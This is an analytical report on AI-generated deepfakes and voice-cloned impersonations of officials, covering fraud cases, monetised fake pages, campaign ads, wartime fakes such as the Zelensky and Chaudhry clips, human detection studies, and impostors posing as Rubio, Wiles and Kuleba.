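The fifth row is at least ten times the first, but this ratio doesn't reliably measure the growth in forgery of American officials because the rows count different things. The Cold War counts cover documents that someone, often an editor or minister who had received one in the post, handed to an American official. The recent counts cover clips that anyone can see by opening an app, and journalists worldwide look for them. A single forged document could also circulate for decades, as the field manual did, while a video on X is usually forgotten and replaced within days. The American officials counted only what they thought was Soviet or Soviet-allied work, whereas the 156 incidents include pranks, frauds and jokes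 by anybody. Some contain no forged words, such as a picture of Trump in a costume. Without the Trump cases, the rate falls to 33 a year.

Secondary Infektion is the most useful comparison. It planted nearly as many suspected forgeries a year as BOOM debunked in the campaign against India, and it operated mostly before generative AI worked well. Posting online had already removed the need for postage, a friendly editor and months of preparation. Part of the rise since the Cold War is therefore due to the internet, and nobody has separated its effect from AI's.

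### Criminals

Impersonating officials for money is now a common form of fraud in Southeast Asia. In the Singapore case, as Beltran describes it, someone claiming to be the secretary to the cabinet sent the victim a WhatsApp message inviting him to a private meeting. On the Zoom call he saw what appeared to be the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, with the country's president, a cabinet minister and several foreign dignitaries, discussing funds connected with the Strait of Hormuz. The fake Wong thanked him for coming. A supposed lawyer then arranged the transfer of S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) to an account that no longer exists. The victim might have doubted a single impostor, but everyone else on the call treated the prime minister as genuine, which gave him a reason to do the same.

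In February 2025, fraudsters in Italy impersonated the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, using only a fake voice. Wealthy business people received calls from people posing as his staff, and then from the fake Crosetto, who asked for money to free Italian journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The story sounded plausible because Iran had released an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, weeks earlier. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. Police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

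Apart from the technology, this fraud repeated the Le Drian one, with the same office impersonated, the same secrecy and the same kind of hostage story. Chikli's gang needed a mask and a performer, and took more than 50 times as much. AI made the impersonation easier to produce, but the targets were no richer and the story was no better. Its main effect was probably to let more people attempt the fraud and call more targets in a week. Like the Singapore case, the Italian one is a 3 on the success scale, even though Moratti's money never reached the fraudsters.

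The Mexican network that police broke up in October 2026 is the best evidence against the idea that AI creates new criminals. The alleged leader had been treasurer of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013 and already had a criminal record, according to Diario Amanecer. If the scheme was running by 2021, as the authorities believe, it began about two years before cheap voice cloning became widely available online. The group also used older tools, which El Imparcial's *Cae Luis Miranda Contreras, exfuncionario de Michoacán, junto con su esposa* (2026) lists as photographs, names and official logos. It allegedly tried to deceive a company that makes technology for high-security identity documents by offering it a government contract in return for a large sum in cash.

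The security ministry spoke of "substantial amounts of money", according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026). All five suspects are in custody awaiting trial.

### Politicians paid by the view

The strongest evidence for a new kind of forger comes from Facebook. The Australian broadcaster ABC found a cluster of accounts posting deepfakes of politicians, including the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and Senator Pauline Hanson, whom they usually portrayed as a heroine. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) reports that most of the accounts appeared to be run for money. Some earned it through a Meta programme that pays for popular posts, and more linked to fake news sites full of advertisements. One account in Vietnam set up a "Team Pauline Hanson" group with almost 50,000 members.

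In Britain, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a man who ran a Facebook page with 192,000 followers and filled it with Islamophobic deepfakes of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan. He was a devout Muslim who had memorised the Quran. Meta paid him $1,500 a month, according to endhitz in *Grok Chose Reform*.

Both forgers made money from views, so neither needed anyone to change a vote or send money. In the cost model, V, the value of a success, is a fraction of a cent per view, and a viewer who shares the clip to denounce it is worth as much as one who believes it. The platform also pays most of the delivery cost, because its software chooses the audience. Nobody could have made a living this way at Cold War prices, but now that fabrication is almost free and the platform supplies the viewers, a man can do it from home on a page whose politics he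 does not share.

### Parties

Unlike forgers who disguise where a fake came from, partisans can deliver one openly, and in the United States the law helps them. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, note that broadcasters have "no power of censorship" over a legally qualified candidate's advertisement, so a station cannot refuse one because it contains a deepfake.

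Political campaigns have used generative AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the 2026 election cycle, most of which did not disclose it to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Not all of these contain forged statements, since campaigns can also use AI to draw a background or a crowd. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) singles out the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm. Democrats have used deepfakes too. In New York's mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's team published realistic ones to smear his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and to flatter Cuomo.

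### What the incident databases show

The most careful attempt to collect such cases is the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which a group at Purdue University began in June 2023. Its coders record who made and shared each fake and what the maker seems to have wanted. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts about 70 of its cases from the 2024 American presidential election by whether the fake looked realistic and whether it flattered or attacked its subject.

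Eight cases (11.6%) were realistic attacks, and seven (10.1%) were realistic flattery. The other 78.3% were plainly unreal, such as a candidate as an angel or a film villain. Most of the makers did not intend to mislead anyone, so they do not count as forgers under the definition that separates forgers from satirists. People making realistic attacks were no more likely than the others to use the newer AI tools instead of older editing software. In that sample, AI had mainly attracted people who wanted to amuse their own side.

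The database can't support a claim about forgery in general because of how its cases are collected. The coders start from English-language news about prominent fakes, then follow links to others, and they concentrate on the United States. They initially excluded audio-only recordings, so the Biden robocall was outside their scope. Telephone fraud or a private message to a minister leaves no public post for them to find. By September 2025, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, could draw from it only 232 images and 173 videos with outside verification, mostly from 2023 and 2024 and mostly from X.

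Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, combined the database with fact-checkers' files and news alerts. They began with 414 samples and dropped 59 because the posts had vanished. Such a study would therefore miss operators who delete old posts, as the accounts targeting India did. Of the 231 samples left after all exclusions, 169 were static images, few of which would contain forged words.

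About 149 of the 231 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August 2024. Postiglione and colleagues looked to the election calendar for the cause, since the Democratic convention was about to open. But on 13 August, X had also given its paying users an image generator with few restrictions on depicting politicians. Trump, Kamala Harris and X's owner, Elon Musk, are the three people who appear most often in the collection. If the generator was the cause, this cluster is the clearest sign that an easier tool brings in new makers at once, though most of them made pictures.

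The widest survey on who makes the fakes, *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024*, covers AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive elections that year. It comes from IPIE, an international panel of researchers on the information environment, and attributes 25% of incidents to candidates and parties and 20% to foreign actors, while 46% had no known source. Paid commercial firms took part in 6%, usually alone, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

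The 46% of unknown origin is larger than the gap between any two groups. The share made by foreign governments could be anywhere from 20%, if they made none of it, to 66%, if they made all of it. The survey also includes harmless uses, such as translating a candidate's speeches, and 38% of the incidents involving parties and candidates were beneficial. Every foreign use was malign, but a foreign agency that helped voters would have little reason to hide and would be unlikely to appear as an incident.

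Responsibility can be unclear even when a case has named suspects. The AI Incident Database's *Democratic integrity* page has a single incident for fakes in Turkey's 2023 election, and lists both supporters of President Erdoğan and Russia-aligned actors as responsible.

Companies that sell deepfake detection have built the larger recent collections, and they benefit from high counts. Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* contains about 1,600 press reports from the latest 12 months, 105% more than in the year before, and it supplied the 156 American cases above. The increase could come from more fakes, more press coverage or both. The database also covers fraud and other deepfakes unrelated to government.

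### Whether states still lead

Governments are still involved in forging officials' words. Storm-1516, an operation backed by Russian military intelligence, more than doubled its output of AI deepfakes between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 and targeted elections in Hungary, Armenia and Moldova, according to Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026). One clip of the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar had 2.7 million views before journalists exposed it.

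States have probably lost their lead in the number of public fakes, if they ever had the lead that the American lists suggest. Domestic parties outnumber foreign actors among the known makers in the 2024 survey, and people with no political purpose are making fakes of politicians to earn advertising money. States still keep at it longer than swindlers, who usually stop once they have the money or the police step in. Storm-1516 can move from one country's election to the next, and whoever runs the accounts targeting India has kept going for more than a year despite suspensions.

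Most of the new forgers already had a way to reach their targets. The parties had airtime, the former treasurer had his contacts, and Southeast Asia's scam industry had its callers and bank accounts. AI gave them the only thing they lacked, a good imitation. The owners of deepfake pages on Facebook are the exception, because they started with neither an imitation nor an audience and got both for almost nothing. Cheap fakes have attracted the most new forgers where distribution is also cheap.

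## Do AI fakes of officials deceive the public?

Some forgers earn money from views alone, so a large audience is poor evidence that a fake has deceived anyone. The actions of newspapers, governments and ordinary people after seeing a fake are better evidence.

### The surrender that Ukraine expected

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications warned the public to expect a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing a surrender. In a notice quoted by the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama (2022), the Center explained what a deepfake was and said its purpose would be to cause panic and trick soldiers into giving up. The Center also claimed that nobody could tell such a video from a real one.

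The fake appeared two weeks later, on 16 March. Hackers broke into a broadcast by the television channel Ukraine 24 and changed its news ticker to show messages in Zelensky's name, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, the digital forensics team of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The messages urged Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and claimed he had fled Kyiv. The same day, according to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, hackers put a video of a fake Zelensky with a similar message on Ukrainian websites. The channel posted the file two hours after it was created.

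Zelensky quickly replied with a short video of his own, calling the fake a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the fake, which was pixelated and had the wrong pronunciation. Nobody has reported that a Ukrainian unit surrendered because of it, so it scores 0.

People often cite the case as proof that advance warnings work. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness credited Ukraine with "pre-bunking and then swiftly rebutting the video" (quoted in Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*), but he also said that the video wasn't very well made. John Scott-Railton of the Toronto research group Citizen Lab told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply quickly. Ukrainians were also used to seeing Zelensky post videos from Kyiv, and few of them wanted to surrender. Because all these causes were present at once, we can't tell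 from this one case how much the warning contributed.

Unlike most Cold War forgers, these forgers had a national television channel that viewers trusted, but it didn't help them. Zelensky, however, could still reach the public. His denial would have been much less effective if nobody could see it, and the scenario in the centre's notice had included Russia shutting down the internet as well.

Some people in Russia did believe the message, which spread there on the social network VK. Some commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

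### The general who admitted losing two jets

Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, chief spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, held a news conference on 8 May 2025, the second day of the fighting with India. Indian accounts then shared a clip in which he appeared to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets, according to The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025). In the clip, he spoke in a mix of English and Urdu, called the loss an emotional blow and prayed for the families of the dead.

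Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, documented at least four Indian news organisations treating the clip as real. News18 Bangla, a Bengali-language channel, broadcast part of it. The Times of India ran the headline "Pakistan admits India shot down 2 of its JK-17 jets", misnaming the aircraft. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published similar stories. All four later took down or rewrote their reports, though the web address of the Times of India story still contained the old headline.

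The pictures came from a news conference Chaudhry gave on 27 December 2024. Alt News found the original, in which the same journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. A detection tool rated the sound 99% likely to be AI-generated and the pictures only 3%. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, had already exposed the clip. BOOM followed at 1:15 p.m. on 9 May with an analysis by Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the voice was synthetic and the mouth movements didn't match it (Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). An attentive editor might have spotted the fake without this analysis, because the general in the clip called the fighting Operation Sindoor, which is India's name for its own attack.

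The clip scores 1. Some viewers had doubts and sent it to BOOM to ask whether it was real. Others surely believed it, but nobody surveyed them. The fighting stopped on 10 May, and nobody has linked the clip to a decision by either side.

### The fakes of 2026

A deepfake of Randhir Jaiswal, the spokesman of India's foreign ministry, appeared on social media nearly two weeks into the United States and Israel's military campaign against Iran. It showed him saying that India stood completely with Israel and sternly warning Iran. *Fact Check* (Nair, 2026), published by the Free Press Journal on 12 March, reported that the ministry's fact-checking unit had called the video AI-generated. The Chaudhry clip had deceived the Free Press Journal, among other newspapers, ten months earlier.

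On 7 April an account on X posted a video of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, walking into a military operations room, and claimed that Iran had released it. Payne's *Fact Check* (2026) for the American site Lead Stories found no sign that any official Iranian account had done so, and a detection tool rated the video 71.1% likely to be AI-generated. Khamenei apparently says nothing in the video, so it does not meet the definition of a forged official statement, although the caption falsely attributed it to his government.

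In August, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were spreading deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. The clips had about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even if every view came from a different person in Ukraine, the clips would have reached less than half a percent of the population, and many readers of pro-Kremlin channels presumably agreed with the message already.

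On 7 May 2026 a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of an invented Ukrainian soldier who said he hadn't been home in two years and questioned whether his sacrifice was necessary. It passed 915,000 views, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), seven times as many as the lawmakers drew. The soldier had an advantage over the lawmakers because nobody could issue a denial in his name.

Another Ukrainian fake drew on a real grievance. It claimed that the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Stefanchuk, had announced that, because of an energy shortage, only families with a man in the armed forces would get heating, and that the wives of draft dodgers should keep warm from their husbands. *Russian fake news*, from Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, found the fake on Telegram, Facebook, X and Instagram but gave no view count.

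Two fake videos in November corroborated each other by showing the Indian and Russian foreign ministers giving opposite sides of the same quarrel. On 1 November, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke to reporters at a G20 meeting in Atlanta about talks with Russia, Ukraine and Europe. In the altered version, he complained that a Russian minister had sarcastically told India to settle its own conflict with China first. In the other video, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that trade gave India no right to advise Moscow. Anika K (2026) reported in *Fact-Check* that the Indian ministry had called the Jaishankar video fake by 4 November.

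In the most recent case, a video seems to show the European Union's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, criticising the country. It surfaced as India and the EU were preparing to sign a trade agreement, and Soviet forgers also chose such moments. The Indian foreign ministry and the EU's delegation both denounced the video on 3 December, according to Prokerala's *MEA debunks fake video featuring EU Ambassador, warns against AI-generated content* (2026). The signing is still planned for later in the month.

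| Fake | Known reach | Denial or exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrenders (2022) | Hacked TV ticker and websites, Telegram, VK | Very quickly, by Zelensky on video | 0 |
| General Chaudhry admits losses (2025) | At least four Indian news organisations | Same day, in a Pakistani newspaper | 1 |
| Jaiswal backs Israel (March 2026) | Spread on social media, no count | By 12 March | 0 |
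| Ukrainian lawmakers urge surrender (August 2026) | About 130,000 views | No denial reported | – |
| Stefanchuk on heating | Four platforms, no count | Exposed, delay unknown | – |
| Jaishankar and Lavrov quarrel (November 2026) | Spread on social media, no count | Within three days of the original footage | 0 |
| EU ambassador criticises India (December 2026) | Spread on X, no count | 3 December | 0 so far |

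As with the Cold War forgeries, a fake scores 1 only if a newspaper, broadcaster or politician outside the forger's camp treated it as real. Posts by ordinary users don't count. If they did, every fake in the table would probably score at least 1, because somebody shared each of them. None of the seven is known to have changed a decision.

### Can people tell?

Experiments can test whether people believe such clips, which nobody asked the original viewers. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They presented 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half real and half fabricated, as text, sound, video or combinations of these. Participants judged authenticity more accurately with sound and video than with text alone, because they relied more on how a politician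 spoke than on what he said. Fakes with a synthetic voice were harder to spot than the same fakes with a voice actor.

On that evidence, a written forgery is harder to detect than a video when readers have only the words to judge. Readers of Cold War forgeries usually also had details they could check, such as a letterhead or a date.

In a 2020 survey of about 5,700 Americans, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether deepfakes mislead people more than older kinds of fake. They showed some people invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, and others the same material as a headline or an audio recording. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but about as many believed the other formats. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) summarises a different study, which found that people were more vulnerable to video deepfakes, and more likely to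 share them, than audio deepfakes or "cheapfakes", which are fakes made with ordinary editing. The results may differ because the studies used different material, and all of these fakes were made with tools that are now several generations old.

More recent tests used current video generators. The one closest to officials' statements is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which contains 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven video models. The clips show a single person speaking in public, including in official statements and studio interviews. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers labeled videos of crises as real, generated or uncertain. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips of historical footage, film scenes and nature.

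| Test | AI clips that people called AI | Real clips that people called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | up to 24.0% |
| *Can We Defend...?* | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| *Synthetic Realities*, all methods | 57% | 36% |
| *Synthetic Realities*, video made from a text prompt only | 43% | 36% |

The subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. Participants called 52.6% of synthetic clips fake, compared with 24.0% of real ones, while people who couldn't tell the difference would call both fake equally often. A viewer calling a clip fake therefore roughly doubles the odds that it is. That is some evidence, though much less than a Ukrainian had from knowing that the army was still fighting. Only the text-prompted clips in *Synthetic Realities* come close to being indistinguishable from real ones.

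Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that people thought a cloned voice and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

All these tests warn people that some of the material is fake. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such warning, so they may be easier to fool than the test results suggest. But a viewer at home can also check a news site, or may have known the minister's manner for years, and either could help them spot a fake. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

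The video tests also leave out the most common type of fake. Most of the fakes of Indian officials that Alam examined began as genuine footage, while the clips in *DF26* are entirely synthetic. This difference matters more to fact-checkers than to viewers, because a fully generated video has no original to find. Alt News exposed the Chaudhry clip by finding the original footage, and The Quint, an Indian news site, did the same for the Jaishankar clip. That is conclusive in a way that a detection tool's percentage isn't. Detection software is little help with synthetic video either, since Shykula and colleagues found that the best deepfake detectors did barely better than chance on their clips.

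A forger imitating a particular minister would probably start from a photograph, and AI detectors catch fewer videos made that way. In *Can We Defend...?*, AI models trained to detect generated video caught an average of 70.5% of clips made from text alone, 42.7% of those that began from a supplied picture, and 28.3% when the generator also had a picture for the last frame. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, because a 30-second clip from Wan3.0, a generator that Alibaba released in August 2026, costs $6, according to gen-ai.news.

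### Is the shortage one of fakes or of believers?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argued that many more fakes need not produce many more false beliefs, even if people can't reliably spot them. Most people see little misinformation because they get their news from mainstream sources. A small minority, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, seeks it out and already has more than it can read, so extra falsehoods compete for the same readers. Better quality also changes little, in their view, because forgers could already make convincing images with editing software and often didn't bother.

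In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. They concluded that misinformation works when people want it, and that policy aimed at the supply would not address the cause.

The contrary view, that speed matters because a fake needs only to appear before its denial, comes largely from people who work on wars. *Truth is the casualty* (Reuters Institute, 2025) reports that Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May 2025, the first day of the India–Pakistan fighting. He said it felt as if a month's worth had arrived within hours. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, argued during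 the Iran war that verified information often comes late in a fast-moving conflict and that falsehoods fill the gap immediately (Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*).

There was plenty of evidence of demand for false news in May 2025. Indian television channels falsely reported that the army had entered Pakistan and that the port of Karachi was in ruins, which took no AI. One image said to show Karachi came from an Israeli air strike on Rafah, according to Global Voices. The Jaipur Dialogues, a nationalist outlet with more than 459,000 followers on X, posted its policy on 8 May: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." The outlet, whose YouTube channel also shared the Chaudhry clip, would not have changed this policy because of a better detection tool.

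The Zelensky fake also fits this pattern. It was distributed very effectively, but there was no demand for it in Ukraine, its target, and it failed there, though some people in Russia accepted it.

But demand for fakes isn't fixed, and a war raises it sharply. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, noticed that Indian users felt little need to invent things at first, because the authorities had held press conferences with images of the strikes. Fakes surged afterwards, and Jacob thinks television channels were frustrated by how little the government was telling them. If that's right, the supply of genuine news affects the demand for fakes, which is easy to miss in an argument based mostly on elections.

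Old footage meets much of this sudden demand for free. It can be passed off as showing a burning port anywhere, but it can't make a particular general say something new. Chatterjee noted that unconfirmed reports of India shooting down two Pakistani jets were already circulating when the Chaudhry clip appeared. The clip added an apparent confession from the other side, which let an editor write "Pakistan admits" when the honest wording was still "unverified reports claim". AI's contribution to false belief in this case was small in volume and specific, and forged official statements have always contributed in the same way. The difference is speed, since this one aired in Kolkata within a day of the general's real news conference.

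Speed helped it get past the editors. Jacob recalled that news used to pass through a desk before it reached the presenter, and wondered what presenters now receive directly on their phones. Checking was also harder. India had blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including the newspaper Dawn's, and ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts. These blocks must have kept some Pakistani denials from Indian viewers. According to Rizvi, people who asked Grok, the chatbot on X, whether stories were true often got invented or outdated answers.

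Speed seems to have mattered less to people with a better source. When videos of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire spread during the Iran war, President Trump said he called his generals to ask whether they were real and was told they were not. The videos contained no official's words, but they show that a convincing fake can reach the top of a government and be exposed by a phone call.

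The least tested claim is that fakes deceive more people in languages with fewer fact-checkers. A model can now write a script in Urdu or Bengali as readily as in English, so a forger no longer has to arrange a translation, as the KGB's man in Rangoon did. Nobody has measured whether more people are deceived as a result, and the political experiments used American politicians. The Indian cases can't settle the question because India has several busy fact-checking sites.

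The demand-side account better explains who believes a fake and why none of these seven clips changed a decision. The supply-side account is right about the first few hours, when people badly want news and an official's voice can turn a rumour into a report. Only one of the seven clips supports this, which is weak evidence, though that clip was also the most successful.

### Fewer successes than the Cold War forgeries?

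Among cases with a known outcome, one of five AI fakes (20%) scored 1 or more, compared with nine of 15 Cold War forgeries (60%). Even if the two AI fakes with unknown outcomes had also scored 1 or more, the AI share would be three in seven (43%), still below the Cold War forgeries' 50% under the least favourable assumption.

These cases don't show that AI fakes fail more often. The samples are so small that a gap as wide as 20% against 60% would appear by chance about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. A more serious problem is that the two sets of cases were selected differently. The American lists favoured forgeries that newspapers had printed, while most of the AI cases are known because a ministry or a fact-checker exposed them, and an exposed fake almost by definition scores 0.

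The size of the distortion depends on how much likelier a success is than a failure to get onto the list. Call that ratio *k*. Then

observed odds of success = *k* × true odds of success

Successes make up 60% of the listed Cold War forgeries (odds of 1.5) and 20% of the recorded AI fakes (odds of 0.25). These shares depend on *k*, how many times likelier a success is to be recorded than a failure, which nobody knows for either period. If *k* was 6 for the American Cold War lists and is 1 for today's fact-checkers, the true success rate in both periods is 20%. If *k* was 50 for the Cold War lists and is 1 today, the true rate then was about 3%, and AI fakes succeed far more often.

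The evidence lacks a count of attempts, especially the failed ones that nobody wrote about. The British files list attempts but seldom their results. Today the platforms hold upload records and view counts, even for clips that very few people saw, but researchers without access to this data will mostly find fakes that someone has debunked.

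## Do AI impersonators deceive other officials?

Outsiders learn of a fake voice message to a foreign minister only if a recipient reports it or the impersonator publishes a recording. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the people whom impersonators approached, and few of them want to admit they were deceived.

### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025 someone created a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal users choose their own display names, and this one was not the Secretary of State's real email address, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted one an invitation to talk on Signal.

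Reporters got these details from a cable that the department sent to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. The department thought the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate" the recipients with AI-generated text and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts. It named no suspect and suggested that diplomats warn their outside contacts, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

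Nothing published shows that anyone believed the messages impersonating Marco Rubio. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", and Fortune (2025) found no public evidence that they had fooled anyone.

The official's statement is the best of this evidence, but it is weak. The official spoke anonymously for a department with an interest in the answer, and the department could know only what the recipients chose to tell it. "Unsuccessful" may also mean only that nobody gave up a password, and a minister could still have briefly believed a voicemail. The cable did not identify the five recipients, so reporters could not simply ask them. The case probably scores 0, but a short-lived 2 is possible.

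Rubio's on-the-record remarks are more informative about how ministers react. Psaledakis reports in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators* that, according to Rubio, foreign ministers called the State Department "within days" of his taking office in January 2025 to ask whether he had just texted them. These messages came before the ones from June. The ministers who called had doubts, but they thought it possible that an American Secretary of State would text them out of the blue. Ministers with no doubts had no reason to call, so Rubio would not have heard from them.

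The cable also described a separate campaign that began in April 2025 and, as far as the reports show, used no cloned voice. Someone posing as a State Department official wrote to the private Gmail accounts of think-tank scholars, activists, journalists and former diplomats. The sender copied a state.gov address and a department bureau's branding, and showed "extensive knowledge" of the department's naming conventions and internal documents. The messages invited targets to a meeting, and following the invitation would link an outside application to their email and give the sender lasting access. Security companies attributed the campaign to hackers associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service. These forgers put their effort into current office practice, which the KGB often got wrong.

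### Two impostors and one chief of staff

In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received calls and texts from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The messages did not come from her number, but the sender seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been generated by AI. Others received texts that they initially took for official White House requests, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*.

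One message asked for a list of people whom Trump might pardon, which a chief of staff could plausibly want. Other messages gave the impostor away. Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff*, a partisan blog's article that quotes the Journal at length, lists the mistakes:

- The impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer herself.
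- In one case the impostor asked for a cash transfer.
- Many of the messages had broken grammar and were more formal than Wiles usually is.
- Some of them arrived while she was travelling in the Middle East with the president.

A Cold War press officer would have recognised all of these signs except the request for cash. American officials then exposed forged letters by noting that the supposed author was out of town on the day of the letter, or would never have greeted a friend so stiffly. A language model would have fixed the grammar, so the impostor either didn't use one or used it badly. FBI officials told the White House they did not believe a foreign nation was involved.

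In August 2026 it emerged that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged texts with another person impersonating Wiles. A British official said that Burnham had thought he was writing to her, but quickly grew suspicious and reported it to the security authorities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). The official described the exchange as a few messages "of no significance". A White House official confirmed the exchange and said it was unrelated to the earlier breach of Wiles's devices, according to NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*.

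This is the best evidence that an impersonator has recently deceived a head of government, since officials in both capitals acknowledged the exchange and the British had no reason to invent it. It is also a 2. But no report mentions AI, and writing a few short texts doesn't require it. Burnham had been prime minister for only four weeks when the story broke, so he can't have had much experience of how Wiles writes.

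### The FBI's warnings

The FBI first warned on 15 May 2025 that people had been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. It said many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. The impersonators sometimes sent a link, supposedly to move the conversation to another app, and used it to steal accounts.

In December the FBI said the activity had begun in 2023, earlier than it had previously reported. Impersonators had posed as cabinet members, White House staff, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had also approached officials' relatives and friends. Some asked for a copy of a passport or a money transfer, while others asked about trade and security negotiations. These requests suggest that both swindlers and spies were involved. The FBI did not say how many groups it was tracking, how many people had received messages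 or how many had believed them.

Some impostors also asked for an introduction to someone the victim knew, or for a code that would copy the victim's contact list. They then wrote to the people on the list, posing as the victim or someone else those people would expect to hear from, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials*. Each success therefore means the next attempt takes less work to deliver, because the forger now has private numbers and knows who talks to whom.

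An impersonation campaign that steals its victims' contact lists can sustain itself. If each list has *m* names and a share *s* of them fall for the next message, each victim leads to *ms* more, and the campaign grows as long as *ms* is above one. With a list of 200 names, a success rate of 0.5% is enough to hold it steady. These figures are invented, and real lists overlap, which slows the growth. AI helps the campaign impersonate each new victim, who may be a congressional aide no professional mimic has studied.

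In June 2026 the FBI said that Russian intelligence officers were trying to steal the backup recovery keys of high-risk users' Signal accounts (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*). This is hacking, not forgery, but a forger would learn from old conversations the kind of details that the fake Wiles did not know. In October, before the midterm elections, the bureau warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices to take voters' money and data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

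### The senator and the former minister

In September 2024, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed the office of Ben Cardin, the Democratic chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The email asked for a Zoom call, an ordinary request from a Ukrainian politician to the committee's chair, and Cardin had met Kuleba before.

SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes* quotes a notice from the Senate's security office, which said the appearance and voice of the man posing as Kuleba were "consistent" with past encounters. The man asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, adding, "I need to know your answer." He then asked loaded questions about the coming American election. Cardin and his staff became suspicious, ended the call and contacted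 the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

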